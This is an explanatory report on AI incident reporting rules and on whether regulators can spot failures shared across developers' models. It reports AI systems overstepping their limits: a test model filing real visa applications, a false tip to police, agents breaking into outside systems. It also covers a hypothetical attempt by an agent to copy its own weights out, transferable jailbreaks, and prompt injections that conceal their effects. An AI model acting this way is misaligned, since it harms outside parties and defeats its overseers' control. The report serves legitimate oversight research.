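# Can regulators detect systemic AI risks from incompatible monitoring reports?

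## What regulators receive and what they look for

Post-deployment monitoring, which EU product law calls post-market monitoring, is the collection and analysis of data on how an AI system behaves after release. Most of the work falls to developers, the companies that make AI models or systems and place them on the market. They also test their products before release, but tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and the public uses the products in ways no tester tried. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the purpose of monitoring is to detect that something has gone wrong and to keep enough context for somebody to work out why.

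Governments have begun to require developers to share some of their monitoring results. The reports are uneven because developers mostly choose for themselves what to measure and because laws define an incident in different ways. Besides judging one company's product, a regulator may want to find failures that appear in models from several developers at once. This can happen because the models share training data or a software library, or because the same trick gets around the safety training of all of them. A developer that sees only its own data will usually mistake its part of such a pattern for bad luck. An analyst at a public authority could recognise the pattern if the reports are similar enough to compare.

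### Plans, figures and incident reports

At a large developer, automated filters screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs. Slower, more thorough classifiers then check the flagged conversations, and a periodic review of the combined logs looks for failures that the filters miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Harm that is spread thinly over many users may never appear in a developer's logs and may come to light only through complaints, police reports or the press.

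Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Its developer's monitoring plan sets out what the company will measure after release, how, and when it will act. The plan might require a classifier to read one session in a thousand, and engineers to investigate if more than 2 in 10,000 of those sessions contain an unrequested deletion. The periodic figures are the results of that measurement, such as 1.4 per 10,000 last quarter. An incident report describes one harmful or potentially harmful event, such as the agent erasing a customer's order records when the backup had also failed, and is sent to an authority or a public database.

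Each of these is hard to interpret alone. An absence of incident reports may mean that nothing happened, or that the plan included no measurement that would have caught an incident. A rate of 1.4 per 10,000 means little without the plan's definition of a deletion. The account of the lost order records may show what caused the loss, but not how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

Regulators seldom hold the full set of monitoring documents. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, developers keep the monitoring plan on file as part of their technical documentation, and authorities can ask to see it. Developers must also report serious incidents. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data, but not to send anyone regular figures. California comes a little closer by requiring its largest developers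 to send the state periodic summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but these are assessments, not failure rates. Regulators are therefore least assured of receiving the document most useful for comparing developers, a regular count of failures with a known definition.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies use to build products. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products built on it. The Act presumes that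 a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

That definition applies to individual models. If a very capable model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it poses systemic risk in the legal sense even if no other model has that ability.

The other meaning of "systemic" refers to a cross-model pattern, in which models from several developers fail for a shared reason. For example, eight modest medical chatbots might all rely on the same software library for reading units, and a bug in the library might turn micrograms into milligrams. None of the eight would come near the legal threshold, and each company would see only a few odd dosage complaints, but together the failures would be systemic in the ordinary sense. The two meanings overlap where many products depend on one powerful model, because a fault in that model spreads along the value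 chain, as in the legal definition. Elsewhere they differ, and an authority that organises its work around the legal term will file each report under the model concerned and may never ask whether a competitor's model failed in the same way. From here on, "systemic" has the cross-model meaning except where the AI Act's term is at issue.

### European duties and when they apply

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, roughly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit scoring, or as safety components in regulated products. Their developers ("providers" in the Act) must report serious incidents, meaning those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The developer has 2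 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. To meet the deadline, the developer may first submit an incomplete report, so regulators often learn the cause later, if at all.

Secondary accounts differ on whether anyone must file such a report today. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act to postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the main obligations of their developers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and are not among the provisions listed as postponed. Read literally, both have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

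They have very little to apply to, though, because both articles bind developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Under the revised Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. The recitals extend this grace period to later copies of the same type and model. The most plausible reading is therefore that the monitoring and reporting duties formally apply but have little practical effect for now. A steady flow of Article 73 reports is unlikely before December 2027. The same amendment replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, due by September 2027.

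The European reporting duty now in force is Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk in the legal sense. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the July 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets limits of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm. The five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches.

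### American duties

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident" and defines it by four triggers, which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
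- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident, though an earlier version would have required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline, so developers that serve both states will have to meet different deadlines under the same definition.

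The federal process is newer and looser. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for AI, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and that this is "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement, which includes no penalty, form or list of reportable events. Days later the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design the procedure, which is still to come (Hoefer,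 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Three federal agencies have defined some of the terms in the meantime. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator has set. An event can count as a control incident even if it affects no outsider.

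Some countries outside Europe and the United States also impose reporting duties, but these are less suited to detecting systemic AI risks. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report within hours, but they cover security breaches rather than faults in a model's behaviour.

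| Duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | Formally applies; high-risk classification starts December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | No | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Only a model's deception of its developer | Applies |
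| New York, RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours, as announced at signing | As in California | Starts January 2027 |
| White House statement | Federal officials | Immediately | Not specified | No penalty named |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | The three agencies | No legal deadline | Yes | Voluntary |

Deadlines set in days also make these systems look faster than they are, because the legal clock starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Hoefer describes another episode that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were notified in early October. Nearly all of that delay came before any 15-day limit could start, and its length depended on what the company was monitoring for. If one company searches its old logs in September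 and another does so in December, the same failure in the same month will appear as two separate events about three months apart, unless the reports give the date of the event as well as the date of the notice.

### Whether near misses count

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether near misses are reportable affects how much material an analyst will have more than any other difference between the regimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats both harm and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts alleged "near harm". The EU's definition of a serious incident requires that harm has occurred, as do California's first three triggers. Only California's fourth trigger, deception of the developer, can cover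 an event before anyone is hurt.

Suppose an agent tries to copy its own weights to an outside server and a network filter stops it at the last step. Article 73 would not require a report. In California, the reporting duty would depend on whether the agent deceived its developer along the way and whether the episode shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which two companies could judge differently in good faith. The federal practices, which are voluntary, clearly cover it as either a control incident or a control near miss, which they define as an occurrence that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

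The regimes have already diverged in this way over a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required OpenAI to give that notice but may not require notice of the next incident.

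GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, wants legislators to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The case for this is strong for anyone looking for shared failures, because deaths and infrastructure failures have so far been rare, and a handful of reports a year is too few to show a pattern, however well they match. Near misses are more common and happen earlier. But they are easier than deaths to overlook or define away, so the number a company reports depends heavily on how hard it looks and how strictly it reads the definition. A rise in near-miss reports from one developer may only mean that it hired a better monitoring team. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries build near-miss tracking into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

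The triggers also differ in the causes they cover. Under the federal definition, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. This excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or a model gives way to a jailbreak (a technique for getting round safety training). The distinction makes sense for engineers who want to know whether the model or an attacker caused the problem. But it also means that a jailbreak that works on several developers' models, which is a clear cross-model pattern, will not appear among the control incidents. The White House task force has a wider remit that includes jailbreaks, so the federal government may still receive those reports that way.

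### Reports that never meet

An analyst can compare only the reports that reach the same office. In the EU, national authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident they receive, so the Commission could in principle see them all. But under the EU's amended Article 75, a developer that builds a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office, with exceptions for certain sectors. A start-up that builds a competing hiring tool on the same model reports to a national authority. If the model is at fault, the first reports go to different offices, and someone has to notice that they concern the same fault.

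There is no such meeting point between jurisdictions. California's reports stay with the state, which is to publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. That summary can show that incidents happened, but it can't be used to match individual reports with European files. The AI Office may use what it collects with its investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. In Washington the procedure is still being planned, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the sharing of incident information among its topics for future work. The White House task force did call in November for less duplication among incident-reporting rules, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). Less duplication would help companies, and it would also help analysts if it led to one shared form, but it could instead lead to fewer reports.

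Some of the best information never goes through an official channel. A group of developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI has agreed to share warnings about exploitable flaws, attempts at unauthorised access and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of the agreement's use as unclear. Companies also publish incidents under rules they set themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI released its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Public databases collect press stories and volunteer submissions and sort them into their own categories.

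Events in the summer of 2026 suggest what these separate files may contain. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once OpenAI's break-in was public, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. That disclosure showed the rest of the industry what to search for, but the case was spectacular. Smaller failures don't attract such attention, so an analyst has to rely on counting to detect them.

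### What pooling adds

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters to combine developers' counts. Suppose eight developers each monitor for the same failure, and experience suggests that each should receive an average of 1.5 reports of it per quarter from stray errors and misunderstandings. This quarter, each receives 3.

Twice the usual number sounds alarming, but with numbers this small it is not. If reports arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing 3 or more when 1.5 are expected is

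1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2) ≈ 0.19.

Even with nothing wrong, any one developer would see a quarter like this about one time in five, so no sensible company would open an investigation on that basis. If it tracked 200 kinds of failure and set its alarm at that level, it would investigate about 38 false alarms every quarter on average. With the alarm set at 1%, it would investigate at most two on average.

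An analyst who receives all eight sets of reports should expect 8 × 1.5 = 12 reports, but she has 24. The ratio is still two to one, but because independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count, the chance of 24 or more is about 0.15%. This is far below the alarm threshold, so she starts asking what the eight products have in common. Pooling the reports makes the same doubling easier to detect because the expected count grows with the number of developers, while the typical random fluctuation grows only with the square root of that number. With eight developers, the doubling is about 2.8 times as large relative to the noise.

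The gain is easily lost if developers label the same failure differently. If four of the developers file it as "unauthorised action" and the other four as "tool error", an analyst who searches under either label finds 12 reports where 6 are expected. A count at least that high would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so an alarm set at 1% does not go off under either label, even though the regulator has all the reports needed to trigger it.

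| Reports counted together | Received | Expected | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 3 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Four developers | 12 | 6 | 2% |
| Five developers | 15 | 7.5 | 1.03% |
| Six developers | 18 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Eight developers | 24 | 12 | 0.15% |

With these numbers, at least six of the eight companies must share a label to trigger the alarm; five fall just short. The 2% figure also holds only if the analyst knows about the split and has halved the number of reports she expects. If she believes all eight companies use "tool error", she expects 12 reports under that label, finds 12, and concludes that the quarter was normal.

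The calculation relies on assumptions that real reports will often violate. The expected number of reports must be known, which requires some idea of how much people use each product. The underlying rate must be steady, and each report must concern a separate event, so that an outage affecting forty customers is not counted forty times. Most importantly, the eight counts must vary independently when nothing is wrong. A widely read news story can break that last assumption by prompting users of every product to report things they would otherwise have ignored. Suppose this happens in one quarter out of ten and doubles the reports to every developer. The chance of 24 or more reports without any new fault then rises from 0.15% to about 5%, and the analyst's alarm will go off falsely more often than the 1% she intended.

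## Failures that several models share

In the last example, the reports from eight developers doubled in the same quarter. The cause doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does affect where an analyst should look. A shared jailbreak, which works on several models, tends to produce a burst of reports about quite different harms. A fault in a common dependency, such as a base model, library or cloud service, affects only the products that use it. Correlated failures, in which models fail on the same inputs more often than chance would produce, may not raise any count.

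### Shared jailbreaks

The finding that jailbreaks carry over between models goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on freely downloadable models that also worked on commercial chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains that attackers can therefore refine an attack on an open model, whose workings they can inspect, and then send the identical text to a larger proprietary one. This also makes monitoring harder, because the early trials can take place on the attacker's own computer, where no developer keeps logs. The first report may therefore reach an analyst only after the technique has matured.

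One explanation is that models come to encode text in similar ways, so a gap in one model's safety training tends to recur in another's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from three families. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each. They also measured how similarly the models encode harmless text. For each of 10,000 ordinary prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model encodes most similarly, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped.

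A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more alike. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Jailbreaks transferred between two models more often after one was trained to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

Contests in which people attack AI agents for prizes give some idea of how often the same attack works on more than one model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. One reusable attack worked in 58% of the test scenarios on a Google model and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

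For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a later contest on 15 models. These were prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in an email, file or web page hijack an agent, rather than jailbreaks typed into a chat. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

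How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So a new attack reported by the best-defended developer probably threatens other developers' models too, while one reported by a poorly defended developer may affect only similar products. The exact figures call for some caution because contestants could reuse attacks that had worked on another model, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the contest.

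A more recent test found that attacks carried over between models much less often. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle payments, includes 2,809 attacks run on all 14 models at three of its levels. Only 83 of these produced an unauthorised transfer on any model. Of those, 43 worked on a single model and none on more than five, for an average of 1.7 models out of 14. But attacks carried over far more readily when measured by whether a model requested such a transfer, rather than whether one went through. If that holds elsewhere, reports of completed harm will make an attack look specific to one product, and only reports of near misses will show that several products share the weakness.

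Even an attack that transfers well may be hard to detect in pooled counts. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the most transferable attack worked on other models about 43% of the time on average. Suppose an attack found on one of the eight developers' models also works on 43% of the other seven, or about three, and so affects four in all. If it doubles the reports at those four, the analyst receives 18 reports where she expects 12. The reports from the four unaffected developers add only noise to that total. Chance alone produces 18 or more about 6% of the time, so her 1% alarm does not go off.

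An analyst needs the text of the attack, or a good description of it, to pick out the affected reports, since they may have little else in common. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. One such attack might make an email assistant hide an urgent deadline, and another might make a coding agent insert a back door. Sorting reports by harm would put these two in different categories, and a search for exactly matching text would miss the connection because the wording varies slightly.

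Users won't always report an attack either, because they may not notice it. Nearly all the contest's scenarios required the agent's final answer to conceal the attack. The strongest evidence is therefore similar inputs that first appear in several developers' logs within a few days or weeks of one another.

### Correlated failures

Models can also fail in the same way when nobody is attacking them. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse hiring decisions as a group, even if that algorithm is more accurate than whatever each would have used alone. If the shared algorithm overlooks a good applicant, every employer does too, whereas an employer judging independently might have hired that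 person.

Researchers disagree about how much harm shared failures do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But a market can do well on average while the same few people lose every time, and a regulator may care about those people.

Buying from different developers helps companies avoid the problem only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They took models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

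| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages cover only cases where both models failed, so they do not show how often that happens. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The differences between pairs are more informative. On both leaderboards, models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures.

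Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure, error consistency, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

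(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the probability each model gave to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those of other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

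Errors in the tests might partly explain why models seem to share more mistakes as they improve. When the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. The trend is probably at least partly real, but multiple-choice tests can't measure how large it would be for failures that harm people.

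Newer models make fewer mistakes, and those that remain are concentrated in a few areas. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Some concentration is unsurprising because 58% of the questions include images, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

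Two models can be weak in the same category without their failures being correlated. Both may be bad at counting coffee mugs, for example, but miscount them in different pictures. However, Kelly and colleagues give two example questions, one about mugs, that models from several developers failed.

Kim and colleagues simulated how correlated judgements could affect job applicants. Up to 20 firms rank the same people for the same job, each using a language model picked at random, and each interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms judged independently, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. With the language models, the share was around 20%. Part of the difference is reasonable, because somebody unsuited to the job should rank low with every firm. The rest would be hard to see in monitoring data, because each tool rejects three-quarters of applicants by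 design and an ordinary rejection is not an incident. The most likely sign would be one person complaining about several companies, which an authority could notice only if it searched its complaints by complainant as well as by product.

### Why separate failure rates are not enough

Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000 inputs, use the same definition of failure, and each report a failure rate of 10%. The reports are fully compatible, but the models could have failed on the same 100 inputs or had no failures in common.

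In general, if one model fails on a share p of the inputs and the other on a share q, the share r on which both fail must satisfy

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q).

Two models cannot fail together on more inputs than either one fails on, so their joint failure rate is at most the smaller of their individual rates. The lower limit is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, because some failures must then overlap. For example, two models that each fail on 60% of inputs must fail together on at least 20%. If each fails on 10%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and it would be 10% × 10% = 1% if their failures were independent.

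| Both fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1% (independent) | 18% | 81% | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 1 |

Both developers would report a 10% error rate in every row, but the rows differ greatly for anyone who relies on both models. Suppose a hospital uses the second model to check the first and catches an error whenever the second model gets the input right. It would miss no errors in the top row, an error on one input in 100 if the models fail independently, and an error on one in 10 in the bottom row. Eight such models would all fail together on one input in 100 million if their failures were independent, but the same individual error rates could also mean that they all fail together on as many as one in 10.

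Real pairs of models can fail together almost as often as their individual failure rates allow. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were wrong together on about 22% of questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often across all questions, so each model's own failure rate must also have been about 22%. Independent models with those rates would have failed together on about 5% of questions, so no one could have inferred the overlap from the two rates alone.

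Reporting failures in finer categories narrows the range of possible overlap. If both developers report that their models each failed on 100 inputs, all within the same category of 125, the models must share at least 75 failures, because 100 + 100 − 125 = 75. But smaller categories disclose more about individual results, and if every input is its own category, the reports reveal the result for every input.

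After release, each developer's customers send different inputs, so aggregate reports from live use would miss correlated failures even if every developer filled in the same form. Detecting these failures requires running the same inputs through several models, preferably more than once. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only about 86% when they had to solve every variant of a question on repeated attempts. With one run per input, two models that share a weakness may seem to differ because one happened to answer correctly.

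Pooling reports helped with the sudden doubling but would not reveal a blind spot that all eight models have had since release. The failures it causes would already be among the 12 reports that the analyst expects each quarter, so she would see 12 again and correctly conclude that nothing had changed.

### Common dependencies

Products that share a component can also share its faults. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether algorithmic decision systems built from the same parts tend to treat the same people alike. A shared part can also stop working. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for much of the web, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and many other services. Cloudflare traced the outage to a configuration file that had grown too large for its software. Reports from the two AI developers would have shown competing products failing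 within the same few hours, although neither model had changed.

That failure was easy to find because users noticed at once and the supplier explained the cause. A shared part that keeps running but gives wrong results is harder to find. Base models are the best-studied example. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. One of them adds vision to a language model closely related to the other. Across the Hugging Face data, a shared architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement on errors, and a shared developer with about 7, above a baseline of roughly 40%.

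*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from one provider tend to have the same vulnerabilities. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that a jailbreak that works reliably on one model carries over more often to others with the same base model, though its title indicates that even models trained in the same way are not all vulnerable to the same attacks. An analyst who learns of a reliable jailbreak could start by checking products on the same base model, but shouldn't assume that all of them are affected or that products on other base models are safe.

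Shared instructions can also make different models fail in the same way. At one level of *APort Vault*, the prompt told the models to comply with requests, and 13 attacks got past 13 of the 14 models. The researchers attributed this to the instruction rather than the quality of the attacks. If many deployers copied the same badly written instructions into their products, reports about unrelated models could show the same failure.

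If a component is at fault, the products that use it should fail and comparable products without it should not. This pattern may be hard to see from the dates of the failures. The eight medical chatbots described earlier share a library that turns micrograms into milligrams. Their developers will install the faulty update on different days, perhaps months apart, so the dosage complaints will start at different times and look unrelated. Sorting the complaints by library version would show that they all begin with the same release and stop with the one that fixes it.

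That comparison requires reports that name the component and its version. The developer may not know these details, because software libraries often include other libraries and a supplier may not disclose which base model its service runs on. Even a complete list of components would not identify models that have become similar without sharing any known part. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on errors, compared with 2 points for having the same developer.

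Shared mistakes sometimes suggest a connection between models that no document mentions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Two models that give the same wrong answers to thousands of questions, almost without exception, are unlikely to have developed those errors independently. A regulator who had both models' answers to each question would have good reason to ask the companies what the models have in common.

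## Why two developers' monitoring figures do not match

Kim and colleagues could compare text-unicorn with palmyra-x-v3 because both models answered the same questions and Stanford marked their answers against the same key. After release, developers serve different customers and each evaluates its own model. Even if two companies measure carefully and report honestly, their figures may not be comparable, because each decides what to count and how to look for it.

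### What the figure counts

Suppose that in one week the coding agent deletes files nobody asked it to touch in 1,000 of its 10 million conversations, or 1 in 10,000. If the average conversation has eight messages, the rate is 1 in 80,000 messages. If the deletions affect 800 of the agent's 2 million users, the rate is 1 in 2,500 users. All three figures describe the same week, and the highest is 32 times the lowest.

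An analyst can convert a rate per message into a rate per conversation if the developer publishes the total number of each. Converting to a rate per user is harder because she also needs to know how many failures happened to the same person. Comparing figures from different reporting periods raises a similar problem. If 0.04% of users are affected each week, the share affected over a 13-week quarter could range from 0.04%, if the same people are affected each week, to 0.52%, if they are always different people.

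The definition of the event matters just as much. One company may count every file the agent removed without instruction, while another counts only those the user could not restore. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that makes such choices explicit by requiring every monitoring question to state who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period.

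A test of the template covered conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The number of conversations those records covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, largely because some of the 2025 records cover many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Neither rise shows that chatbots became more dangerous, since press attention and chatbot use may also have grown.

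### Which conversations the developer checks

A developer that reads a random one in 1,000 of those 10 million conversations will read 10,000 and find, on average, one deletion a week, with none in more than a third of weeks. If the developer publishes its sampling rate, an analyst can scale the count up, but the estimate will be very noisy. Scaling fails if the sample leaves out a kind of use, such as use by business customers whose contracts forbid inspection.

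Even within one company, the choice of what to search can change a rate greatly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs that it thought might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

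Three incidents in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, almost entirely because the second search included so many transcripts that were unlikely to contain an incident. If two companies had each published one of these figures, the company with the higher rate would have looked reckless in comparison.

A less obvious mismatch arises when developers split their traffic differently between model versions. Suppose two developers each release an update that cuts failures from 2 to 0.5 per 10,000 conversations. One moves 90% of its traffic to the new version at once, and the other moves 10%. Their overall rates for the period will be 0.65 and 1.85 per 10,000, although the corresponding versions fail at the same rates. Reporting each version separately would remove the discrepancy, but this is possible only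 if the logs record which version answered.

What a developer logs and how long it keeps the logs also limit its ability to correct a figure later. If two companies adopt a new definition in December, one that keeps logs for a year can recount the whole year, while one that deletes them after 30 days can recount only November. Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines that call for developers to record inputs, outputs, model version and settings, while collecting as little personal data as possible. The paper acknowledges that these two aims conflict.

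Gaps in coverage can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document of that name, reports that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage, which led it to revise its past assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. Such a gap can be filled only if the logs still exist and somebody runs the classifier over them.

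### Two detectors and the same failures

Two developers' figures can differ even when both use the same unit and definition, check every conversation, and run one model version each. Suppose developers A and B each have 1,000 true failures in 10 million conversations. A's detector catches 90% of them and B's catches 45%. After staff discard the false alarms, A reports 900 failures and B reports 450, so A looks twice as dangerous because its detector is better.

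A statistical test would make the problem worse. The gap of 450 is about 12 times the random variation expected between two such counts, so an analyst who knew nothing about the detectors would be almost certain that A's model was less safe, and more certain after another year of data.

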